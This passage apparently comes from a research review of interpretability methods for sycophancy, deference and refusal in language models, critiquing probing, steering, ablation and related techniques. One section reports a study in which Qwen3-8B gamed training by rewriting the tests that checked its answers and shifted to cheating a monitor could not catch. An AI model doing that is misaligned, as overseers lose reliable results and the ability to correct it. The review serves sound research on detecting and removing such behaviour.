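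Vennemeyer and colleagues call the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty an open question. Their two directions, a − t and a + t, could be used to test it, because adding them cancels t and leaves a. If the model has one agreement signal, removing a should make it less likely to accept claims, whether true or false. If it has two mechanisms, removing the direction for one should leave the other working.

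### Praise in prepared replies

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement has a different weakness. Vennemeyer and colleagues inserted the praise themselves, in replies that call the user brilliant or the question insightful, and varied it independently of agreement. This keeps the praise direction from picking up agreement by accident, but it also removes any correlation between the two that a common cause would produce in a model's own replies. The near-zero cosines show that a model represents praise and agreement differently when it processes text that contains them. They provide little evidence about why a model that agrees too readily might also flatter.

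To measure the effect of steering on praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues had the model complete the phrase "you are ..." and used a classifier to judge whether the completion was positive, neutral or negative. The model had to comment on the user. Steering might make it choose a kinder adjective without making it more likely to praise users unprompted. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their tests on more natural conversations concern agreement, and that they lack a comparable benchmark for praise.

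They also ran two tests in which they removed directions. In the first, they projected out all the directions for one behaviour and checked whether a linear score could still detect each of the three behaviours. In later layers, detection fell to chance only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. In the second, they removed the directions for two behaviours and steered Qwen3-30B along the direction for the third, which still changed mainly the third behaviour. Neither test measures the effect of removal alone, so we can't tell from them whether a model stops agreeing or flattering when a direction is removed. For sycophantic agreement, the TruthfulQA questions would be better for measuring this than the main questions, on which the unsteered models produced almost none.

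### Three modes of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues divide sycophancy by motive. A character may agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They wrote a description of each character and of a neutral one, and gave Gemma-2-9B one description at a time as a system prompt. With each prompt, the model responded to the same 948 situations. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken doubts about her treatment.

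Jain and colleagues argue for distinct modes by contrasting outputs with activations. GPT-4o-mini identified the mode from the text 57.8 per cent of the time. It chose among five characters, including one instructed to resist social pressure, so guessing would give 20 per cent. Its accuracy was 92.2 per cent for the resistant character, 72.0 for the approval-seeker, 48.6 for the warm character and 18.7 for the conflict-avoider, which it usually mistook for the warm one. Probes on the activations separated the modes perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer analysed.

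This comparison exaggerates the gap. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies using a rubric, while Jain and colleagues trained the probes on about 3,000 labelled examples. A classifier trained on the same number of replies would be a fairer comparison. The probes also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, and these contained information that was not in the text GPT-4o-mini judged.

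### What perfect separation shows

Perfect separation sounds more impressive than it is in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear classifier can divide N points into two groups in any way whatever if

N ≤ d + 1

where d is the number of dimensions and the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment. Jain and colleagues had 3,032 training prompts and 3,584 dimensions. A linear classifier could therefore have separated the training prompts perfectly even if someone had labelled them by tossing a coin.

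However, the activations do differ by mode, since the number of dimensions alone can't explain the probes' success on new prompts. Jain and colleagues tested the probes on 756 prompts from 189 situations held out of training, where coin-toss labels would have given near-chance accuracy. An algorithm that grouped the activations without seeing any labels also recovered the modes exactly.

But the prompts differ by mode too. Every prompt for a given mode, including the test prompts, contains the same character description word for word. The approval-seeker's description mentions charm, and the conflict-avoider's includes "risk-averse". A program that searched for a few such words would also score 100 per cent, so that score does not establish that there are distinct modes of sycophancy.

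Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 situations without any character description, 20 for each mode and 20 neutral ones. New probes separated the three modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. The descriptions therefore cannot be the only source of the separation, but each mode had its own kind of situation. The warmth situations involved an upset person seeking reassurance, the approval situations offered status or reward, and the conflict situations involved a hostile counterpart. A probe could separate the modes by distinguishing sadness, ambition and anger in the text. Jain and colleagues accept that regularities in the situations' wording may explain the result.

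A better test is whether probes trained with the descriptions work without them. At layer 18 they scored 35 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Recentring and rescaling the two sets of activations raised this to 58 per cent at layer 18 and 82 per cent at layer 22. The cosines between the two sets' average directions for the modes were only 0.08 to 0.12. Something carries over from the descriptions to the situations, but it could be an association, for example between warm characters and distressed people.

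### Adding and removing the modes

Jain and colleagues also intervened on the activations by adding each character's average shift to a neutral run, along the eight main directions in which that character's activations differed from the neutral character's. On average, this reproduced 98 per cent of the approval-seeker's effect, 86 per cent of the warm character's and 40 per cent of the conflict-avoider's. The last two figures are very unstable. Their standard deviations across situations exceed 200 percentage points, and the conflict-avoider's figure was 153 per cent with four directions and 12 per cent with sixteen.

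Removing the directions had almost no effect. Jain and colleagues measured it as

necessity = (KL_removed − KL_random) / (KL_zeroed − KL_random)

where each KL term is the change in the model's next-word probabilities after removing the mode's directions, removing random ones, or setting the whole layer to zero. The score never reached 0.07 for any mode. Part of the reason may be the scale. Zeroing a layer destroys far more than a character's influence, so an intervention that eliminated this influence entirely could still score close to zero. A fairer maximum would be the difference between the ordinary run and the neutral one. Jain and colleagues also removed the directions only at the prompt's last token, and later layers could still consult the description of the character at earlier tokens.

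The modes also have much in common. Their average shifts away from the neutral character had cosines of 0.87 between warmth and conflict avoidance, 0.75 between warmth and approval-seeking, and 0.63 between approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. About 40 per cent of the variance lay along directions that all three share almost exactly. Kumar and Chopra suggest a similar arrangement for sources and users, with a large shared signal and smaller specific ones. Here, though, the shared part may reflect only that all three descriptions are of a character who gives in.

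The evidence from attention heads does not support separate circuits either. Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry, but in their detailed results they describe a largely shared set of heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 disrupted the warm character at least 1.5 times as much as the other two modes when ablated. No head was selective for either of those two modes. This is a single dissociation, which could arise because the warm character is more sensitive to ablation. Jain and colleagues list detailed results for six heads at layer 22, and ablating each one affected the warm character most, even for the heads they consider general.

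### Attention heads and user pushback

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, looked for the place in a model where sycophancy is easiest to change. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Their sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model then changed to wrong ones.

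They trained probes to distinguish these reversals from cases where the model kept its correct answer. Probes on Gemma-3's residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, and probes on its MLP blocks reached 97.3 per cent. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, contained a strong signal. They then steered against the probe directions in each part of the network.

| Intervention | Gemma-3 (% reversed) | Llama-3.2 (% reversed) |
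|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Probe direction in MLP blocks | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Probes were most accurate on the residual stream, but steering there worked poorly, which is further evidence that decoding a property does not identify what controls it. The improvement for Llama-3.2 is substantial, although a random direction in the heads produced about a third of it. The result for Gemma-3 is weak because its difference of 6.3 points could easily be chance. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, of which Gemma-3 first answered about 86 correctly.

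Steering worked best in the heads, but this doesn't show that the models compute sycophancy there. Genadi and colleagues did not ablate the heads, so they cannot say whether reversals depend on them. They also did not compare forms of deference, and a head that responds to a user's doubt might respond the same way to a contradictory document.

Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy with accuracy. Steering Gemma-3 along a truthfulness direction from earlier work improved its first and second answers but barely changed how often it reversed them. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced reversals with little effect on first answers. The cosine between the two directions averaged −0.22 across heads. They conclude that accuracy and resistance to pushback have different mechanisms.

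The choice of examples may partly explain the negative cosine. In the training data, the model's reply is false whenever it concedes and true whenever it refuses to concede, so a probe can distinguish the replies by concession, by truth, or by a mixture such as a − t. To separate concession from truth, researchers would need to add cases in which the model's first answer was wrong and the user was right to object. Such cases exist, since Gemma-3 corrected itself on 11 per cent of the questions.

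The examples in the appendix suggest another division, between the answer and the manner in which it is given. When asked whether the Stegosaurus or humans lived closer in time to the T-Rex, the steered Gemma-3 replied that the user was "absolutely correct to question me", apologised, and then repeated its correct answer. All five examples keep this kind of opening after steering. Five examples are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an intervention can change the answer without changing the deferential manner, so a judge that counted apologies would have missed the improvement.

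### One vector for the whole trait

Many researchers treat sycophancy as a single trait, and this approach has been useful. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues automated the difference-in-means method to monitor and adjust a model's sycophancy at scale. It may seem surprising that a single vector can control sycophancy if, as Vennemeyer and colleagues argue, it has separable parts.

Their answer relies on a result by the researcher Nora Belrose. When the labels in a dataset mix several concepts, the difference in means still overlaps with the direction for each of them. Suppose half of the "sycophantic" examples contain only agreement, along g, and the other half only praise, along p, with g and p at right angles and equally long. The difference in means is then

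w = ½g + ½p

The vector w has a cosine of 0.71 with both the agreement direction and the praise direction. Adding w therefore increases both behaviors, even if the model produces them through unrelated mechanisms. So the success of a single sycophancy vector is not evidence that sycophancy is a single mechanism.

If Jain and colleagues are right that their modes of sycophancy share their largest directions, a single vector captures what the modes have in common and misses only smaller differences. That may be enough for a developer who wants a warning that a model is becoming more sycophantic. Relying on one vector to fix every form of sycophancy is risky, because a vector built mostly from agreement could leave flattery in place.

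The argument for a single trait would be stronger if a vector built only from examples of agreement also increased praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found almost no such effect, but they measured praise with the forced "you are ..." completion. Repeating the test on replies where the model is free to flatter or not would be more informative.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in refusal. They sorted requests that a model should decline, or sometimes declines unnecessarily, into eleven categories, including harmful requests, requests that assume the model has a body or abilities it lacks, and requests too vague to answer. The cosines between the categories' directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error does not explain the differences, because directions calculated from separate samples of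 the same category had cosines averaging above 0.95.

The forms of refusal look like several mechanisms by the standard that Vennemeyer and colleagues apply to agreement. Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on refusal rates. At the reported strength, Gemma-2-9B refused 92 to 100 per cent of the requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control over whether the model refuses.

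Rates close to 100 per cent can hide differences, so the results at lower strengths matter more. At those strengths, the directions for vague and unsupported requests took effect more gradually but led to the same trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals. In Qwen-7B, however, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about their starting value of 50 per cent.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma-2, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model cite the limits of an AI system in every refusal. The direction for incomplete requests made it treat a clear request as unclear in 76 per cent of replies. These differences were less consistent in Llama-3 and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced refusals on grounds of safety.

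Joad and colleagues found a different pattern when they removed directions. Removing the direction for unsafe requests left many other kinds of refusal in place, but removing a direction calculated from all eleven categories weakened every kind. They conclude that refusals share a substantial common component but also depend on parts specific to each category. The size of the specific parts is unclear because the paper's text and one of its tables seem inconsistent about how much removing the direction for unsafe requests affects refusals of those requests.

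### Why cosines cannot count mechanisms

The typical cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 looks like evidence of a partly shared mechanism, but the method could produce it without one, because ten of the eleven directions share the same harmless baseline. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0, 0) for harmless prompts, (0, 1, 0) for hateful requests and (0, 0, 1) for vague ones. The two refusal directions are

(0, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 1, 0)

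(0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 1)

The cosine between them is 0.5, although hateful and vague requests have nothing in common here except that neither is a harmless prompt.

Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence for a shared component. These networks rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, Joad and colleagues selected features that were active more often on refused requests than on harmless ones that the model answered. A small core of features recurred across the categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. The shared baseline can't account for this overlap, because a feature that only marks harmless prompts would not have been selected. Some of the recurring features seem to have more than one meaning, since an automated labelling system associated them with harm in one dataset and with missing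 abilities in another.

Neither a high nor a low cosine between two directions settles whether they share a mechanism. Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were nearly identical, yet removing each had a different effect. The two agreement directions had a cosine of 0.07, but a single agreement signal combined with a truth signal would give the same figure. The tests of representational independence also showed that even directions at right angles can influence each other in later layers.

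### Why adding and removing give different counts

A simple model shows how steering can suggest one mechanism and ablation several. Suppose each of eleven kinds of refusal has a direction made of a shared part s and a part of its own, all of length one and at right angles:

v₁ = 0.71s + 0.71e₁

v₂ = 0.71s + 0.71e₂

and so on. Any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose also that s alone determines whether the model refuses, and that e₁, e₂ and the rest affect only the wording.

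Adding 10 units of any of the eleven directions adds 7.1 units of s, so they all have the same effect on the refusal rate. An experimenter who relied on steering would count one mechanism.

Now suppose a request of the first kind produces the activation 10v₁, and the model refuses whenever it has more than 3 units of s. Projecting out v₁ leaves nothing, so the model no longer refuses. Projecting out v₂ instead leaves

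10v₁ − 5v₂ ≈ 3.5s + 7.1e₁ − 3.5e₂

which still contains more than 3 units of s, so the model refuses. Each kind of refusal would stop when the experimenter removed its own direction and survive the removal of any other. An experimenter who relied on these ablations would count eleven mechanisms, although only s controls refusal. Refusals that survive the removal of another category's direction are therefore weak evidence that the category has its own cause of refusal. Removing s by itself would show whether anything else contributes.

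Ablation can also suggest fewer mechanisms than steering does. Two behaviours might depend on the same signal in early layers but have separate directions in later ones, where steering can change either alone. Ablating the early signal would then remove both. This could be true of sycophantic and genuine agreement, whose directions are almost identical in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that removing the directions for one kind of agreement made the other harder to detect in those layers, but they did not test whether the removal by itself made the model agree less. An experimenter could remove the early direction while the model answers the TruthfulQA questions, where it accepts some true claims and many false ones. If it then accepted far fewer of both but could still answer plain questions, the ablation would suggest one mechanism, even though steering had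 suggested two.

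## How shared, redundant and compensating components defeat the test

Deference to users and deference to sources may depend on a shared early signal, as sycophantic and genuine agreement might. Suppose an early component finds any claim about the answer in the prompt and passes it to two later components, one for users' claims and one for cited sources. An experimenter who removed the early component would see both kinds of deference disappear and report one disposition, although a developer could remove either later component and keep the other.

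To test whether the later components are separate, the experimenter can leave the early one out and restore each later one in turn, by copying in its activity from an ordinary run on the same prompt. These invented figures show what separate components would produce.

| | Defers to users (%) | Defers to sources (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60 | 80 |
| Early component removed | 8 | 10 |
| Early component removed, user component restored | 58 | 11 |
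| Early component removed, source component restored | 9 | 78 |

The shared part may have little to do with deference. For example, it may be a component that only copies text from the prompt into the answer. Some shared part might also explain why, in one test of OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction lowered agreement with sources as much as removing the source direction did.

### When both parts are needed, or either is enough

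Suppose component A registers that somebody has endorsed an answer, and component B carries the answer itself, such as "Saturn". This is a conjunction, because the model defers only if both components work. In a redundant arrangement, A and B each carry the whole endorsed answer by a different route, so the model defers if either works.

| | Conjunction | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both working | Defers | Defers |
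| A removed | Does not defer | Defers |
| B removed | Does not defer | Defers |
| Both removed | Does not defer | Does not defer |

Under conjunction, deference requires both A and B, so removing A, B or both has the same effect and the two look like a single component. Under redundancy, either one is enough, so removing only one changes nothing and both look irrelevant, although together they produce all of the model's deference.

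Real components are rarely all-or-nothing. Suppose A and B are redundant and each independently works on 90 per cent of prompts. The model then defers on 99 per cent of prompts (1 − 0.1 × 0.1). Removing either component lowers this to 90 per cent, a fall of 9 points, so an experimenter would describe both as minor contributors.

Removing both A and B exposes redundancy. A conjunction, where the model needs both, is harder to identify because it gives the same four results as a chain, where A's output is B's only input. If the experimenter removes A and restores B's ordinary activity, deference returns in a chain but not in a conjunction. Different prompts can also separate the parts of a conjunction. A prompt that mentions Saturn without endorsing it should activate only B, and a prompt that vouches for a source but gives no answer should activate only A.

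### Adding components as well as removing them

The experimenter can also run the model on a plain question, where neither component is active, and copy in activity recorded when the same question came with an endorsement.

| Copied into the plain run | Conjunction | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does not defer | Does not defer |
| A | Does not defer | Defers |
| B | Does not defer | Defers |
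| Both | Defers | Defers |

Adding components one at a time finds redundant ones but misses those that only work together, while removing them one at a time does the opposite.

This makes the search much smaller. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads and about 166 million triples, too many to test on every prompt. Removing each head on its own and adding each head on its own takes 2,000 tests, which would identify the members of any simple conjunction or redundancy but would miss combinations of the two. For example, if the model defers when heads A and B both work or when heads C and D both work, removing any one head doesn't stop the deference, and adding any one head doesn't start it.

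The experiments on deference have rarely used joint removal, and none has used it to test whether deference to users and deference to sources have separate components. A drawback of joint removal is that removing more of the network moves its activations further from those it normally produces.

### Backup components

Redundant components both work in the intact model, whereas in self-repair a backup does little until another component fails. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reported self-repair in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. Removing the heads that copy the correct name into the answer reduced the model's preference for that name by only about 5 per cent, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reported similar compensation between whole attention layers in a larger model. This occurred even though the model was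 trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. Some of it needs no backup component, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before its final step. Suppose that size is 1, and that a head contributes 6 units to the stream while everything else contributes 8 at right angles to it, for a total length of 10. Removing the head reduces the length to 8, so after rescaling, the contribution of everything else rises from 0.8 to 1.0. Rushing and Nanda found that rescaling could repair up to 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to the answer's score.

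An experimenter can estimate self-repair by comparing the direct effect with the fall in the score when the component is removed and later layers are free to respond:

share repaired = 1 − (fall after removal / direct effect)

If a head directly adds 2.0 to the log-odds of the wrong answer and removing it lowers them by only 0.6, later layers have repaired 70 per cent of the loss. This estimate is too low if the head normally also works through later components, because without repair its removal would then lower the log-odds by more than 2.0. To identify a backup, the experimenter can look for later components that become more active after the removal, then remove those as well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* exposed the hidden interaction by also removing related heads.

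None of the experiments on deference described above measured self-repair. Gemma-4 would be a good model to test first, because it follows verified sources but barely changed its answers when Kumar and Chopra removed its authority direction. Even with that direction removed at every layer, a backup component could still carry the endorsement in a different direction. If later components became more active after the removal, that would be evidence of self-repair. If they did not, the authority direction was probably never important to Gemma-4's answers.

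### More features than dimensions

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by using directions that overlap. Removing one feature then damages others, including ones the model uses for unrelated tasks.

For example, suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions: an endorsement as (1, 0), a conversation in French as (−0.5, 0.87), and a request for a list as (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting out the endorsement direction changes the French feature to (0, 0.87) and the list feature to (0, −0.87). A French prompt that does not ask for a list keeps three quarters of its French signal. But if a French prompt does ask for a list, the two features add up to (−1, 0), and the projection leaves (0, 0). The model may then reply in English and without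 a list, even though the prompt contains no endorsement.

An experimenter could wrongly conclude that deference and writing French share a mechanism. The overlaps are usually much smaller in 4,096 dimensions, but there may be many more features, so the damage would more likely be slight and widespread.

A better test would subtract only as much of the endorsement feature as is present. On the French prompt that amount is zero, so the model should still write its list in French. If a behaviour still suffers after this subtraction, it probably depends on the endorsement feature. The amount is hard to estimate because other features also contribute to the activation's value along the endorsement direction. On the French prompt, that value was −1 and came entirely from the other two features. Sparse autoencoders can provide an estimate. The linear decomposition that Saha and colleagues used can't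 fully solve the problem, because an invertible matrix cannot separate more directions than it has dimensions.

### Side effects across many behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how often interventions on one behaviour change others. They applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, trying to suppress refusal or to reduce hallucination or bias. They then tested the altered models on a wide range of other behaviours, using 18 datasets in total. Their score for side effects is

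entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

where the average covers the datasets that the intervention did not target. Changes of 3, −4 and 0 points would give a score of 2.9. The score includes improvements as well as damage, so a high value does not by itself mean that the model got worse.

Reasoning changed little, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case. The largest effects were on moral and political judgements and on social behaviours, including sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation. Suppressing refusal made the models significantly more sycophantic.

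This result could mean that refusing a harmful request and disagreeing with a user depend on a common component. Overlapping features could also explain it, and Siu and colleagues suggest superposition but did not test it. General damage is less likely, since the models could still reason. Siu and colleagues also never tried to reduce sycophancy, so they could not check whether doing so would increase refusals.

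Another of their results suggests that side effects often depend on the chosen direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they used two methods to stop the model from inventing facts that appeared in neither its prompt nor its training data. One method also reduced errors that contradicted the prompt, while the other increased them. If a fixed link between the two kinds of hallucination explained these side effects, both methods should have changed the number of contradictions in the same way. A claim that two dispositions share a component is therefore stronger if several independently derived directions have the same side effect.

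Siu and colleagues also tried intervening only when a prompt resembled the ones the intervention was meant for. This is a rough version of the test for superposition, because it skips prompts on which the target feature should be absent. For refusal, this restriction preserved the effect of the strongest interventions and reduced entanglement to about the level of much milder ones. Some side effects remained, so interference on irrelevant prompts can't explain all of them. The restriction worked poorly for bias because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions, so the intervention switched on too often.

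*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. No activation-steering method it tested changed the target behaviour more than the baseline did without also causing greater side effects overall, although this result depends on how the benchmark combines different side effects into one score. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect on the target behaviour and the side effects.

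### Overlap in the weights

Similar problems arise when researchers look for dispositions in a model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety training changes a part of the weights that other training does not. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should act mainly through them, and training on mathematics should not.

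They fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, then kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along chosen directions. The table gives results for their smallest Qwen model, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5.

| Part of the weight change kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half the directions, from a random matrix | 0.52 | 1.68 |
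| Half the directions, those that alignment changed most | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

The directions from alignment accounted for more of the harm than random directions did, but also for more of the improvement in mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect along these directions. An experimenter who had tested only harmful fine-tuning would have mistaken them for a safety component.

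They also measured how much the main directions of different weight changes overlap. For two subspaces with k dimensions each, the score is

overlap = (sum of squared cosines between their axes) / k

which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If the weights had a region for safety, harmful training and the reversal of alignment should both have changed it. Instead, the strongest overlap was generally between harmful training and training on mathematics. Activations gave a similar result, as two sets of harmful prompts did not always overlap more with each other than with harmless prompts.

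These measurements could easily miss a small component. Two 100-dimensional subspaces that share 99 dimensions score 0.99, even if the remaining direction controls whether the model refuses. Such a component is plausible because Joad and colleagues weakened every kind of refusal by removing a single direction. Ponkshe and colleagues' results are good evidence that the largest weight changes are not specific to safety, but weaker evidence for their broader claim that safety is not linearly separable.

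Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison with mathematics would also be useful for studying deference, which they did not test. A researcher could train one copy of a model to defer to users and another to defer to sources, then measure the overlap between their weight changes. A high overlap would suggest a shared component only if it clearly exceeded each copy's overlap with a third copy trained on an unrelated task.

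### Parts that are removable in any combination

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's parts without assuming that they are neurons, heads or directions in its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a report from the company Goodfire and its collaborators, approximate each matrix of weights as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

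Part 1 measures how much of the direction v₁ is in its input and writes that amount along u₁. A second network predicts which parts the model needs on each input. The method requires that removing the unneeded parts, wholly or partly and in any combination, not change the output much.

The words "in any combination" are needed because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 3 to the log-odds of deferring and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the log-odds unchanged, so a method that removed all the apparently unneeded parts at once would classify both as irrelevant. Under the stricter rule, both count as needed, because removing either one alone changes the log-odds by 3.

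The rule also identifies both parts when deference requires both, but not when the parts are redundant. If A and B are each enough for deference, the method can label A needed and B unneeded, because the model still defers whenever A is present. The method also favours the shortest list of needed parts, which makes it more likely to omit B. A developer who then removed A would find that the model still deferred because of B.

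To enforce the rule during training, Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination of removals that does the most damage. In one example, their model gave the word "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With only six parts left in place, the probability rose to 0.895, as if no other parts were involved. But when they instead chose the most damaging combination of removals from the other parts, it fell below 0.0005. The network they found by allowing for such combinations had 150 parts and still did not capture everything. Likewise, a few heads might be enough to reproduce deference to sources without being the only ones involved.

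They also removed two parts that help the model close an angle bracket. The probability of the correct bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without the first part, 0.243 without the second and 0.046 without both. If the two effects were independent and added in log-odds, the probability without both would be about 0.048, so there is little sign that either part compensates for the other.

The method is still at an early stage. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters into about 10,000 parts. The decomposition held up fairly well when the search for damaging removals ran for 20 steps, but failed badly at 160 or more. They do not think complete robustness is desirable, because a thorough search can exploit random interference between parts that the model isn't using, but they have not settled how much robustness is enough.

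They examined pronouns, brackets and emoticons, not deference, and their model is a text predictor that was not post-trained as an assistant. It could still be useful for a first experiment on trust in sources, if it tends to repeat answers that a document attributes to a reliable source.

### Putting a behaviour in a known place

Another approach is to train a network so that a behaviour ends up in a part chosen in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of the network each training example can change. In a simple version, the update to parameter θ from example x is

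Δθ = −η · m(x) · (∂L/∂θ)

where η is the step size, L is the training loss, and m(x) is 1 if the example may change the parameter and 0 if not. The experimenter can then delete the chosen part after training.

The routed part of a network can learn more than the labelled behaviour. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used only the word "California" to train the first number in the residual stream of a small language model. The words most closely aligned with that number afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, and it makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. They also trained a model on children's stories, with only some of the stories about forests labelled. Deleting the routed part removed knowledge of forest stories better than leaving the labelled stories out of training did.

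*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which studies a later version of the method, offers a possible explanation. Unlabelled examples of the material to be removed mainly changed the part of the network set aside for that material. Once a part has begun to specialise, related examples seem to reinforce it.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to post-training. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor caught and penalised only one form of cheating. The model stopped using that form but cheated in another way on about 26 per cent of attempts.

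Ward and colleagues instead added two small sets of new parameters. Attempts that the monitor caught could change only the "forget" set, while other attempts could change both. The model also practised a separate coding task using only the "retain" set. Before ablation, the model cheated detectably on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Removing the forget set reduced all cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. Without this routing, the same procedure left cheating at about 22 per cent, so adding and removing parameters was not enough.

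Although these examples do not involve deference, the method could answer a question about it that ablating a finished model cannot. A researcher could route replies that wrongly agree with users into a removable part, while rewarding agreement with both users and sources. If removing that part also reduced deference to sources, training would have put both forms of deference there without any label linking them. The amount of absorption would be evidence of how closely the two forms are related for that model and training procedure.

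Gradient routing affects the structure being measured, so success in separating the two forms would not show that ordinary training separates them. A control trained without routing would help show how much of the separation came from the procedure. The method also requires labels and new training, so researchers can't use it to learn how an existing commercial assistant works.

### When "no separable components" is the right conclusion

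A search can fail to find separate components because there are none or because it missed them. The failure is much stronger evidence that there are none if the same search succeeds on a model known to have separate components. For example, a researcher could use gradient routing to train a version of the model with one part for deference to users and another for deference to sources, then give it to colleagues who don't know where those parts are. If the colleagues can't find them, their failure to find separate parts in the original model is only weak evidence that it has none.

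Known components should also vary in how hard they are to find. A search that finds a module confined to one layer might still miss a mechanism that is spread across many heads or has a backup. The search should therefore cover several kinds of component, including neurons, heads and subspaces.

Ablations can also provide positive evidence for a single mechanism. If one mechanism's strength determines both rates of deference, the results of different ablations should lie on a single rising curve. Suppose three ablations leave deference to users at 60, 45 and 20 per cent, and deference to sources at 80, 70 and 35 per cent respectively. These results fit one curve. A fourth ablation that left the rates at 45 per cent for users and 40 per cent for sources would not fit, because the same rate for users would go with two rates for sources. With 400 questions per measurement, the standard error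 of each rate is at most about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference between 70 and 40 per cent would be clear.

This is convincing only if the ablations are varied. Removing whole layers would probably weaken both forms and could give a smooth curve even if their mechanisms were separate. The researcher should include the components most likely to affect one form alone, remove them singly and together, and check for backup components. The case is stronger still if removing one small component abolishes both forms but leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gradually restoring its activity brings both forms back along the same curve.

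Even then, the conclusion should state its limits. A defensible conclusion might be that, in this model and on these prompts, no tested component changed one form of deference by more than 20 points while changing the other by less than 5. The confidence intervals would have to rule out effects that meet both conditions.
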